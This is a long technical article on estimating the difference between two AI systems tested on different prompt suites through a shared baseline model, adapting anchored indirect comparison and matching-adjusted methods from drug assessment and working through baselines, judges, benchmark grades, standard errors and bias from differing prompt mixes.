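# Comparing two AI systems through a shared baseline when each was tested on different prompts

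## The problem of two systems that were never tested on the same prompts

An indirect comparison estimates the difference between two things that have not been tested against each other, using the results of testing each against a third. Medical statisticians developed the technique for drugs. Two companies may each test a new drug against a placebo in separate trials, and a health agency then has to choose between the two drugs. A buyer of AI systems can face the same problem when one developer reports how far its new model beats an older model on prompts of its own, and another developer reports how far a competing model beats that same older model on quite different prompts.

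Suppose the developer of system A has built a suite, which is a set of prompts and a method of scoring the answers. Suite 1 has 1,000 prompts, of which 80% ask for code and 20% for a piece of writing, and a grader marks each answer as a pass or a fail. A passes on 73% of the prompts and an older model, C, on 56%. The developer of system B has built suite 2, which also has 1,000 prompts, but 20% ask for code and 80% for writing. B passes on 57% of these and C on 44%. C is the baseline, the system tested on both suites. A system's gap is the difference between its pass rate and the baseline's on the same suite, so A's gap is 17 percentage points and B's is 13.

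The analyst who wants to compare A with B has prompt-level data for suite 1, including the results of A and C on every prompt and features of each prompt, such as its task. For suite 2, the analyst has only a published summary with average results and average prompt features. Comparing averages directly across the suites could be misleading, because C passes on 56% of suite 1 and 44% of suite 2, so suite 2 is harder, at least for C.

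The obvious remedy is a head-to-head test, in which A and B answer the same prompts under the same conditions. This is the better choice when it is possible, and it may take no more than an afternoon if both models are on sale and one of the suites is public. But developers often keep their test prompts private, because a prompt that leaks into a later model's training data no longer tests that model fairly. A suite can't be rerun from its average scores alone. A developer may also have withdrawn one of the models. Some scores come from human raters, who are expensive, and *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) points out that ranking answers side by side may be hard in practice when the answers are long or when each rater has a whole conversation with the model.

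### How drug assessment came to the problem

Agencies that decide which drugs a health system pays for routinely face this problem. *Relevance of indirect comparisons in the German early benefit assessment*, which also covers England, France and Scotland, attributes the need for indirect comparisons to the absence of head-to-head trials and describes placebo as a frequent common comparator. According to *Incorporating multiple interventions in meta-analysis*, older methods looked only at the patients who had received the drugs and ignored the control groups. This is misleading because, as *Treatment Comparison in Rheumatoid Arthritis* explains, part of the improvement in any treated group is a placebo effect, and patients in different trials may have had different prospects to begin with.

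*The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis* (Bucher, Guyatt and colleagues, 1997) introduced the standard solution, which is to compare the two drugs' differences from placebo instead of the two treated groups. Each drug's patients are then still compared with a randomly assigned control group from the same trial. The paper tested the method on two treatments that prevent a form of pneumonia in people with HIV and that had also been compared directly in trials. The indirect comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.37 in favour of one treatment (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.65), while the direct trials gave a risk ratio of 0.64 (0.45 to 0.90), a much smaller advantage. Part of the gap arises because an odds ratio lies further from 1 than a risk ratio calculated from the same data, and chance could account for the rest (p = 0.11). Even so, the paper advised readers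 to seek direct comparisons and warned of the "limited strength of inference" in indirect ones.

Reviewers were slow to adopt formal methods for indirect comparison. *Indirect comparisons*, a conference abstract, found that 26 of 237 reviews used an indirect comparison, few of them with any formal analysis. Some simply added up the treated groups. Its search for methods found only one paper that presented a simple method, Bucher's.

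Bucher's method assumes that patients in the two trials are alike in everything that changes how well the drugs work, a weakness that matters a good deal for prompts. A drug company can often adjust for differences between the trials because it has every patient's record from its own trial, although it has only published averages from the competitor's. Signorovitch and colleagues introduced a method for this situation in 2010 and developed it further in 2012. Their matching-adjusted indirect comparison (MAIC) reweights the patients in the company's own trial until their average characteristics match those published for the other trial. ISPOR's *New Statistical Method Provides Timely Comparative Effectiveness Research* (2012), an announcement from a health economics society, places the 2012 work at the consultancy Analysis Group and the drug company Shire, and attributes it to pressure to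 compare new treatments as early as possible. Because the method was developed among firms with products to sell, it is reasonable to ask for its assumptions in writing, though this doesn't cast doubt on the mathematics.

Companies soon used MAIC in submissions to NICE, the body that assesses drugs for the health service in England. In response, *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 18* (Phillippo, Ades and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the method and recommended when to use it. People often call the document NICE guidance, though according to its preface, it does not formally have that status. In 9 of 11 published applications, the review found little evidence that the adjustment would give a more accurate answer than Bucher's plain method. It recommends that a company first show that some patient characteristic changes the drug's effect, and that the trials differ enough in that characteristic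 to matter, before making any adjustment.

### Anchored and unanchored comparisons

The 2016 document also standardized terms, most of which apply to AI systems with little change. An anchored indirect comparison of A and B subtracts the gap between B and the baseline, C, from the gap between A and C. In the example, this puts A ahead by 4 points. An unanchored comparison leaves out C and compares A's score in suite 1 directly with B's score in suite 2, which puts A ahead by 16. The unanchored result is 12 points higher because A had the easier prompts, and C's own score differs between the suites by exactly that amount.

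Understanding what each kind of comparison assumes requires separating two properties a prompt feature can have. A prognostic feature changes how well systems score. If a long attached document lowers the scores of A, B and C by ten points each, document length is prognostic, but both gaps stay the same. An effect modifier changes the gap itself. The prompt-level data for suite 1 show A passing 80% of coding prompts against 60% for C, and 45% of writing prompts against 40%. A's gap is 20 points on coding and 5 on writing, so the task is an effect modifier for A. (It is also prognostic, since C does better on coding than on writing.) The reported gap of 17 points therefore reflects a suite that is four-fifths coding, and A would show a smaller gap on suite 2.

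Effect modification also depends on the scale, so calling something an effect modifier is ambiguous unless the scale is named. If a system raises the baseline's pass rate from 40% to 50% on one kind of prompt and from 80% to 90% on another, the gain is ten percentage points both times, and the kind of prompt is not an effect modifier on that scale. But the odds of passing are multiplied by 1.5 on the first kind and by 2.25 on the second, so the kind of prompt is an effect modifier when the effect is measured as a ratio of odds.

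Effect modifiers can bias an anchored comparison if their shares differ between the suites, but purely prognostic features cannot. Both can bias an unanchored comparison, which therefore relies on the assumption that the analyst knows everything that makes a prompt hard. In *Methods for Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons in Health Technology Appraisal*, the journal version of the NICE document, Phillippo, Ades and colleagues (2017) call this a far more demanding assumption and one widely accepted to be very hard to meet. Their rule is to use an anchored comparison whenever a common comparator exists.

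Some evidence suggests that the assumption is just as hard to meet for language models. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tried to predict a model's score on altered versions of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, from its results on the original problems. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could observe between the problem sets, but the prediction was still too high for a version that changed only surface details such as the numbers, and further off for a version that changed the logic of the problems. The test had no baseline, so it doesn't measure how much an anchor would have helped. But it shows that predicting a raw score on one set of prompts from results on another can fail even when one set is made by reworking the problems in the other.

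### From trials to suites

The correspondence between the two fields is close enough to set out as a table.

| Drug assessment | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Patient | Prompt |
| Treatment | System (A or B) |
| Placebo | Baseline (C) |
| Trial | Suite |
| Individual patient data | Prompt-level data |
| Published averages of a trial | Published summary of a suite |
| Patient characteristics | Prompt features |
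| Target population | Target mix |

A target mix is the mix of prompts for which the comparison of A and B is meant to hold, such as the mix that a particular buyer's staff will send.

The mapping breaks down in two places, and one of them helps the analyst. A patient in a drug trial usually receives one treatment, and nobody observes what the other would have done for that patient at that moment. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) calls this the fundamental challenge of causal inference. Trials get round it by assigning treatments at random, so that the two groups resemble each other on average. But A and C can both answer prompt 417, so the analyst can see the difference on that prompt and average such differences over the suite to get the gap, without randomisation. Purely prognostic features cancel exactly because both systems faced the same prompts. In a trial they cancel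 only approximately, so Phillippo and colleagues have to add the condition that the sample is large.

Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Miller, who explained why comparing two models question by question is more powerful than comparing their averages, and by Wang, who found that it can be several times more powerful. One pair of answers is still a noisy measure of the gap on a prompt, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run. The analyst also has pairs only for suite 1. If the summary of suite 2 gives separate margins of error for B and C, combining them as if B and C had answered separate sets of prompts will usually overstate the uncertainty of B's gap. The analyst cannot calculate the right figure without knowing how often B and C failed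 on the same prompts.

The mapping also breaks in a less welcome way, because trials recruit patients while suite builders choose their prompts. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (Chandler and Ishak, 2026) points out that trials often enrol narrowly defined groups under strict criteria, but a trial still has to take its patients from among the people who have the disease and come to a clinic. A suite builder can write three hundred more coding prompts by tomorrow. A developer who knows where its model does well can therefore fill a suite with such prompts and still report every score truthfully.

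Test cases can be chosen selectively for legitimate reasons. NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence*, part of a briefing on AI that reads mammograms, notes that most of the studies it covers had added scans from people with cancer, to raise the share of cancers above what screening would find. With too few cancers, a study has little to measure. But the resulting average is over a mix of scans that doesn't occur in any screening programme. Similarly, an average over a suite of prompts doesn't describe any natural population unless someone designed the suite to represent one. Prompts also tend to come in families, such as several rewordings of one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* accounts for this by resampling whole questions when it estimates uncertainty. An analyst who counts every rewording as a separate prompt will overestimate how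 informative the suite is.

### Precedents in AI

As of December 2026 there seems to be no published study that applies MAIC to AI systems. The nearest precedent is a medical study of software that marks possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. Several companies sell such software, and most trials have tested one product against colonoscopy without it. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) combines 48 of these trials, covering 16 products and 38,986 patients, in a network meta-analysis, which extends Bucher's idea to many treatments at once, with standard colonoscopy as the shared baseline. Without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 8% of patients in one trial and 80% in another, so a product's raw detection rate means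 very little unless it is compared with the baseline rate in the same trial.

The study compared the trials by country, patients' age and doctors' experience, found no concerning differences, and did not reweight the patients. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection systems for adenomas during colonoscopy*, took a similar approach with 21 trials and nine products, and advised caution about the differences between products because so few trials had compared them directly. These networks do compare AI systems indirectly, but their units are patients, whom the trials recruited and randomised, so they do not show how the method behaves with prompts.

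Network meta-analyses have compared the accuracy of language models, including *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Other papers use reweighting. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) weights the prompts of an existing benchmark to predict one model's score on a different set, without using a baseline. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) uses weights to test which of two models is better when the prompts shift. In both papers, a prompt's weight is how common such prompts are in the target set divided by how common they are in the source set. Calculating this properly requires knowing the whole distribution of prompts in both sets. MAIC can work with the averages a competitor has published, which are all the analyst in the example has for suite 2.

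The case for using MAIC on prompts therefore rests on argument rather than a track record. The weighting and subtraction work the same way whether the rows of data are patients or prompts. The method requires the same baseline in both suites, a record of the features that change the gap, and enough prompts in suite 1 of the kinds that make up suite 2. An analyst has to check these requirements for the particular suites being compared, because experience with drugs can't show that they are met.

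## Checking that the baseline is the same in both suites

Before subtracting one gap from the other, the analyst has to establish that both developers tested the same baseline, C. An anchored indirect comparison calculates (A − C) − (B − C), where C cancels and leaves A − B. If the developer of B tested a slightly different system, C′, the calculation becomes (A − C) − (B − C′), and the estimate of A − B is off by C′ − C.

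In the example, A's gap is 17 points and B's is 13, so A leads by 4. Suppose the developer of B had let C reason for longer, and C had passed 48% of suite 2 instead of 44%. B's gap would shrink to 9 points and A's lead would double to 8, even though neither A nor B had changed. If the developer had instead cut C's reasoning short, so that it passed only 38%, B's gap would grow to 19 and B would lead by 2. Adding prompts would narrow the margin of error, but it wouldn't remove the bias from running C differently in the two suites.

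Developers also have little reason to get C's best performance, since a weak baseline makes their own system's lead over C look larger. If both developers understated C's performance by the same amount, the two errors would cancel, but an analyst can't assume that they did.

### What has to match

The analyst should be able to fill in every row of this table for both suites.

| Item | What to find out about C in each suite |
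|---|---|
| Model version | The dated version, since a provider can update a model without changing its name |
| System prompt | The full text of any standing instructions, and any filter on the answers |
| Sampling settings | The temperature (how random the answers are), the length limit and the number of attempts per prompt |
| Tools and reasoning budget | Which tools C could use, and how many steps or tokens it could spend |
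| Test software | The package and its version, the layout of the prompt and any worked examples in it |
| Scoring rule | How the software finds the answer in the response, what counts as a pass and how it averages |
| Judge | The model or people who grade, their instructions and the order in which they see answers |

Test software, scoring rules and judges affect every system in a suite, but their effects cancel in the gap, as those of a purely prognostic feature do, only if they move every system by the same amount. The effects can differ greatly between systems. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for several models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using two common prompt layouts, one that lists the lettered options and one that leaves them out. Mistral-7B scored 72.4% with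 the options listed and 50.1% without, while Falcon-7B scored 25.9% with them and 40.2% without. With Falcon-7B as the baseline, Mistral-7B's gap on the same questions is 46.5 points in the first layout and 9.9 in the second.

The same paper describes an early case that drew attention to the problem. Researchers compared three implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The implementations gave widely different scores and even ranked the models differently. Even the choice between averaging over questions and averaging over subjects moves an MMLU score by several points, and developers often don't report which they used.

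Standard software hasn't removed the problem since then. *SafetyRepro* (2026) ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three widely used test packages with nominally identical settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and by up to 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages score different things; one, for example, uses the probability that the model assigns to each listed answer. So even if both suites used "TruthfulQA, zero examples, temperature 0", they may have measured C differently.

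*There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) isolated the effect more strictly. It held the questions, model weights and decoding fixed and varied only the test configuration, in 26 ways that all appear in code people use. One model scored 31% under one configuration and 89% under another, and a different model moved from 11th of 12 to first. When two models ranked next to each other, they tied on the questions that both answered consistently across configurations. So if A and C are close in ability, the gap between them may come almost entirely from questions whose outcome depends on the configuration.

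Tools can matter as much when C works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Pro with a standardized set of tools and 55.4% inside the product Claude Code. Papers commonly present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances, so a 9.5-point difference in the baseline could be larger than the actual difference between A and B.

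The evidence on scoring rules is harder to interpret. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both ask models to rate the severity of software flaws and to attribute attacks. The benchmarks ranked the same ten models quite differently, with a Kendall's tau of 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones. They had incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers, but they also had different prompts, so the scoring rules may account for only part of the disagreement.

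We can also use the prompt-level data from suite 1 to predict C's pass rate on suite 2. In suite 1, C passed 60% of the coding prompts and 40% of the writing prompts. If C is the same system in suite 2, and the prompts of each kind are about equally hard in both suites, it should pass 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44% of suite 2, which matches the figure in the summary. A figure of 52% would have been a reason to write to B's developer. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, though, because the check can't distinguish a stronger C from easier prompts, and a change in prompt difficulty could offset a change in C.

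### Win rates against a fixed model

In some suites, a judge, usually another language model, compares the tested system's answer with C's and picks the better one, rather than marking each answer as a pass or fail. The developer then reports how often its system won. The popular benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard work this way. The win rate already measures the system against C, so there is no separate baseline score to subtract.

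To get from two win rates to a comparison of A and B, an analyst can use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every system a single strength, and the difference between two strengths is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. It follows that

odds(A beats B) = odds(A beats C) ÷ odds(B beats C).

If A beats C on 80% of prompts, its odds are 4 to 1. If B beats C on 60%, its odds are 1.5 to 1. The odds of A beating B are then 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a win rate of 73%. Even with identical prompts, this calculation requires the judge to be transitive. If it prefers A to C and C to B, it must also prefer A to B, and by the amount the odds imply.

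Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested that requirement in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, compare 20 models' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, taken from the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, because judges tend to favour answers in a particular position. For selected sets of three models, the researchers counted the prompts on which a judge's preferences contradicted each other. With GPT-4-Turbo, this happened on about 4% of prompts when at least one model was far from the other two in quality (6% in one such set), and on 8.5% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23% of prompts, however close the models were.

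One of their results lets us check an indirect comparison against a direct one. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half the time against the other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus with a win rate of 0.68. With GPT-4o as the baseline, GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also beat Claude 3 Opus at 0.68, but the observed rate was 0.72. The judge may not be the only cause of this four-point gap. Even if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly on each prompt, it can fail for win rates averaged over many prompts when the models are good at different things. The error matters to the analyst whatever its cause, because it is as large as A's whole lead in the example.

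The choice of baseline also affected the rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each model once as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking. On average, 61% kept their position between any two rankings. Even a swap between neighbours counts as a change here, and the averaged win rates contained no cycles in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. So the choice of baseline is unlikely to reverse a large difference between A and B, but it could easily reverse a small one.

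To fix this, they replace the fixed baseline with a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and the Bradley–Terry model turns the results into ratings. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 95.0% to 96.4% on one measure and from 82.1% to 86.3% on another. Because a full tournament requires many comparisons, they also propose one modelled on Swiss chess tournaments, in which a model joining a leaderboard of 20 needs about 5 opponents instead of 19, with nearly identical results. The analyst here can't use either version, since both require judging A against B on the same prompts, but the advice on judging still applies. Showing each pair in both orders reduced contradictions by 17% to 44% for the stronger judge, compared with assigning the order at random. Letting the judge reason step by step, or declare ties,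 made contradictions more common.

The study used one set of prompts and two judges that are now old. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews the work since then and similarly describes intransitive judging as common, variable between models and tasks, and worse for weaker judges. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) objects that these inconsistencies arise mostly in close comparisons, which often matter least for recovering a ranking of many models. That is a fair defence of leaderboards, but it doesn't much help a buyer choosing between two systems of similar quality, because the buyer's decision depends on a close comparison.

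An analyst should be even more reluctant to combine a win rate from one suite with marks out of five from the other. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines a separate kind of inconsistency for this case, in which a judge marks one answer higher than another but doesn't prefer it when comparing the two side by side.

### AILuminate's reference system

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit industry association MLCommons, builds a shared baseline into its grades. It tests chat systems with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 hazard categories, such as hate and defamation. According to MLCommons, each language has over 24,000 prompts, half of them private. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) define a system's score as the percentage of its responses that violate the benchmark's standard. Every grade except the highest depends on that score divided by the score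 of a reference system.

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference's rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference's rate or more |

MLCommons builds the reference from the two best-scoring systems with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It uses the worse of their two scores, both overall and for each hazard, so one model may set the standard for hate and the other for defamation. Dividing by the reference helps because the automatic evaluator flags too many harmless responses as violations, and it makes the same kind of mistake when it scores the reference.

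Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time as small open models do. The reference also varies across languages. MLCommons prints the grade boundaries for each hazard, and dividing the boundary for Poor by 3 gives the reference's violation rate. The first two columns below show the results of this calculation for MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* and *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*. The third comes from a Chinese trial version, *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, using the boundary between Good and Fair divided by 1.5.

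| Hazard | English | French | Chinese (trial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 22.5% | 27.6% | 45.6% |
| Defamation | 17.9% | 12.5% | 32.0% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 24.4% | 30.1% | 59.7% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.9% | 22.7% | 46.5% |

So MLCommons measured the reference separately in each language. This is acceptable if the reference consists of the same two models each time, because C also scores differently on suites 1 and 2, and an anchor is used to correct for such differences. But the results don't name the two models. Under the rule, they are the best two "on the benchmark", which allows a different pair for each language. The published French list contains only two models that clearly fit the definition, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini, while the English list has several more, so the pairs may well differ.

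The same grade can therefore mean different things in different languages. A system that gave violating responses to 8% of the defamation prompts in both languages would be graded Very Good on that hazard in English and Good in French. If it gave violating responses to 14% of the indiscriminate weapons prompts in both languages, it would be graded Good on that hazard in English and Very Good in French.

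The overall grades contain an instructive case. In English, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists Gemma 2 9b as Very Good and Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation as Good. In the French results, MLCommons gives the same two systems the opposite grades. The reference can't explain the reversal, because both systems face the same reference within a language, and dividing two scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Gemma really did have the lower violation rate in English and the higher one in French, as far as the evaluator can tell. But nobody can infer from the grades whether Gemma itself behaved worse in French, since a stricter reference would also have lowered its grade. For the same reason, a system graded only in English can't be ranked against one graded only in French until MLCommons confirms that the same two models stood behind both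 references. (The English list also grades Mistral Large without the moderation filter, as Fair, which is why the checklist asks about filters.)

### Baselines that almost always fail or almost always pass

The Chinese trial also shows that when the baseline often violates the standard, a system that does so far more often can still avoid a Poor grade. The boundary for Poor is three times the baseline's violation rate. For child sexual exploitation that would be 137%, so MLCommons caps it at 100%, and a system that violated the standard on 99% of those prompts would still be graded Fair. The cap applies to 9 of the 12 hazards. MLCommons graded none of the 15 anonymous systems in the trial Poor overall.

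A baseline near 0% causes a different problem when the analyst subtracts pass rates. Suppose C had passed 1% of the prompts in each suite. A's gap would be 72 points and B's 56, so A would lead by 16, as in the unanchored comparison. A system that fails nearly everything scores about the same on both suites even if one is harder, so subtracting its score doesn't correct for the difference in difficulty. The same is true of a system that passes nearly everything, and A and B would then have almost no room to beat it. Ratios don't solve the problem, because C's pass rate could double by luck, from 2 prompts in 1,000 on one suite to 4 in 1,000 on the other. On multiple-choice tests, the problem arises when the baseline scores no better than guessing. Falcon-7B's 25.9% on ARC is about what guessing would give, since nearly all the questions have four options.

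The same holds for win rates. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tried 22 baselines on Arena-Hard-v2.0 and found that the strongest and weakest models made poor ones. Nearly every system loses to the best model and beats the worst, so the results barely show how the systems compare. The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Developers often pick an old model as the baseline because readers know it, but as models improve, that baseline loses to more of them.

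### Bridging two versions of the baseline

If the baselines turn out to differ, the analyst can measure the difference and remove it. A bridging test runs C and C′ on the same prompts, and the estimate becomes

A − B = (A − C) − (B − C′) − (C′ − C).

If the analyst has the prompts from suite 1 and access to C′, it is best to run C′ on suite 1. This gives A's gap over C′ directly, so the original C is no longer needed and both suites share a baseline again. The analyst must run C′ with the settings that B's developer used, since different settings would create a third version of the baseline.

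When that isn't possible, the analyst may have to use a comparison of C and C′ on other prompts. This bridging test adds an error of its own. If the margins of error are 3 points for A's gap and 3.5 for B's, the margin for their difference is the square root of 3² + 3.5², or 4.6 points. A bridging test with a margin of 3.5 raises it to 5.8. Sometimes no bridging test is possible. Biderman and colleagues mention that the developers of the first Llama model had to copy the scores of two rival models from their reports, because neither rival was publicly available. The analyst can then at least report how large the difference between the baselines would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, A's lead disappears if C′ is 4 points better than C.

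*dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on a new family of language models, gives some idea of how large such differences are. The researchers rescored rival models with their own test software and compared the results with the published scores. Across 18 comparisons, the median difference was about 2 points, which they took as support for their software. Two coding results differed by about 13 points because the original developers had generated or processed the answers differently. For A and B, a 2-point difference would be half of A's lead.

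The result of a bridging test also depends on its prompt mix. Suppose C′ beats C by 6 points on coding and by 1 on writing. On suite 1's mix, which is 80% coding, the correction is 5 points, and B leads A by 1. On suite 2's mix, which is 20% coding, the correction is 2 points, and A leads B by 2. The analyst can't settle which system is ahead by examining the baseline more closely, because A's 17-point lead over C and B's 13-point lead over C′ already come from different mixes.

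## Subtracting the two gaps, and the bias from a different prompt mix

When both suites have tested the same C, the comparison itself takes a single subtraction. Bucher's estimator is

A − B = (A's gap in suite 1) − (B's gap in suite 2).

Suppose the developers of A and B release new versions and test them against C on larger suites of 4,000 prompts each. Suite 1 now has 70% coding prompts and 30% writing prompts, and suite 2 has 30% coding and 70% writing. Prompts of each kind are equally hard in both suites, and the systems pass the following shares of each kind.

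| System | Coding | Writing | Suite 1 | Suite 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50% | 60% | 53.0% | 57.0% |
| A | 70% | 64% | 68.2% | not tested |
| B | 58% | 72% | not tested | 67.8% |

A's gap is 20 points on coding and 4 on writing, which averages 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 4 = 15.2 points over suite 1. B's gap is 8 points on coding and 12 on writing, which averages 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 12 = 10.8 points over suite 2. Bucher's estimator therefore puts A ahead by 4.4 points.

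The summary of suite 2 doesn't give B's pass rate on each task. The table includes it so that readers can compare the estimate with the right answer, which a real analyst never has.

### The margin of error

The variance of the estimate is the sum of the variances of the two gaps:

Var(A − B) = Var(A's gap) + Var(B's gap).

The 95% confidence interval, as Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Undertaking network meta-analyses*, explain, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that variance. C cancels out of the estimate but not out of the error. It answered different prompts in the two suites, so good luck in one does nothing to offset good luck in the other. (If the suites shared some prompts, the two errors would be related and the formula would need another term.)

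Within a suite, the calculation starts from the difference on each prompt, which is 1 if A passes and C fails, −1 if C passes and A fails, and 0 if they agree. The paired standard error that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. For pass-or-fail marks it has a simple form, which follows from a result that Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives:

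standard error of a gap = √[(r − d²) / n],

where r is the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two systems passes, d is the gap and n is the number of prompts.

If each system disagrees with C on 30% of prompts, the standard error is √[(0.30 − 0.152²) / 4,000], or 0.83 points, for A's gap and 0.85 points for B's. The standard error of the difference between the two gaps is then 1.19 points, and the interval for A's lead runs from about 2.1 to 6.7 points.

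Treating A and C as if they had answered separate prompts would raise the standard error of each gap to 1.08 points and widen the interval to between 1.4 and 7.4. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that the paired spread depends on how often two models disagree, not on how hard the benchmark is. The analyst therefore needs to get the rate at which B and C disagreed from the summary of suite 2 or from B's developer.

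If that rate is unavailable, Wang has a rule of thumb: across many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For B, that would be 0.74 points, somewhat below the 0.85 in the example. But the rule is based on pairs of models whose scores are less than five standard errors apart, and B is more than twelve standard errors above C. The unpaired figure of 1.08 is therefore safer, as long as B and C tend to do badly on the same prompts.

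The standard error needs a further correction when prompts come in related families. Miller calculated standard errors for real scores on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and got 1.34 points when accounting for the passages and 0.44 when not. For a gap, the corrected formula subtracts the average difference from each prompt's difference, adds up the results within each family, squares the family totals, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If the correction doubled both standard errors in the example, the interval would run from −0.3 to 9.1 points, and A's lead could be due to chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a single random-effects model reproduces Miller's paired and clustered results for two systems and extends them to any number of systems,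 which is useful if suite 1 tested several candidates against C.

The analyst can also reduce the noise by running A and C on suite 1 several times and averaging the scores. Wang distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time, and finds that the second is usually larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. But the analyst can't rerun suite 2, so even if A's gap had no error, the error in B's gap would leave a margin of ±1.7 points, compared with ±2.3 now.

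### How many prompts a shared baseline costs

A head-to-head test would have needed far fewer prompts. If the differences on single prompts have variance σ² in every comparison, the indirect estimate has variance σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the suites. A head-to-head test on n prompts has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the formula in Thorlund and Mills (2012), in *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis*:

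n = (n₁ × n₂) / (n₁ + n₂).

Two suites of 4,000 prompts each are therefore about as informative as one head-to-head test on 2,000 prompts. The indirect comparison takes 16,000 answers, because C also has to answer every prompt, while the head-to-head test takes 4,000.

The smaller suite limits the precision of the indirect comparison. Thorlund and Mills give the example of 1,000 patients in one comparison and 10,000 in the other, which are as precise as a direct trial of 909. If B's developer had used only the 164 problems of HumanEval, suite 1's 4,000 prompts would have made the indirect comparison as precise as a direct test on 158 prompts. Increasing suite 1 to a million prompts would have raised that figure only to 164.

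For language models, even the figure of 2,000 may overstate the precision of the indirect comparison, because σ² can differ between comparisons. Wang describes a case in which two systems closely resemble each other but both differ greatly from the baseline. If A and B disagreed on only 15% of prompts, a head-to-head test on just over 1,000 prompts would be as precise as the indirect comparison using both suites. An outdated baseline is likely to make the indirect comparison even less precise relative to a head-to-head test if A and B have both moved away from that baseline in the same direction.

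Thorlund and Mills reduce the effective size further when several studies of the same two treatments disagree by more than chance would explain. They measure the disagreement with I², the share of the variation between studies that is not due to chance, and multiply the number of patients on each side by one minus that side's I². With 6,000 patients on one side and 8,000 on the other, and I² at 50% and 25%, the effective size drops from about 3,430 to 2,000. An analyst with only one suite on each side can't calculate I². A's gap might still vary a good deal from one suite to the next, and the interval of 2.1 to 6.7 doesn't include that variation.

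### The bias from a different mix

One reason for such variation is the prompt mix. Suppose the buyer's own prompts are 30% coding and 70% writing, like those in suite 2. B's developer measured a gap of 10.8 points on that mix. A's gap would be 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 4 = 8.8 points, not the 15.2 that its developer reported. A is therefore 2.0 points behind B on these prompts, even though every value in the confidence interval puts A ahead.

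The size of the error follows from writing out A's gap on each mix. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares of coding prompts in suites 1 and 2, then

A's gap on suite 1 = s₁ × (gap on coding) + (1 − s₁) × (gap on writing)

A's gap on suite 2's mix = s₂ × (gap on coding) + (1 − s₂) × (gap on writing).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

bias = (s₁ − s₂) × (gap on coding − gap on writing),

which is 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 points, the distance from −2.0 to 4.4. B's gaps on the two tasks don't appear, because its developer tested it on the mix in question, though they would matter for any other target mix.

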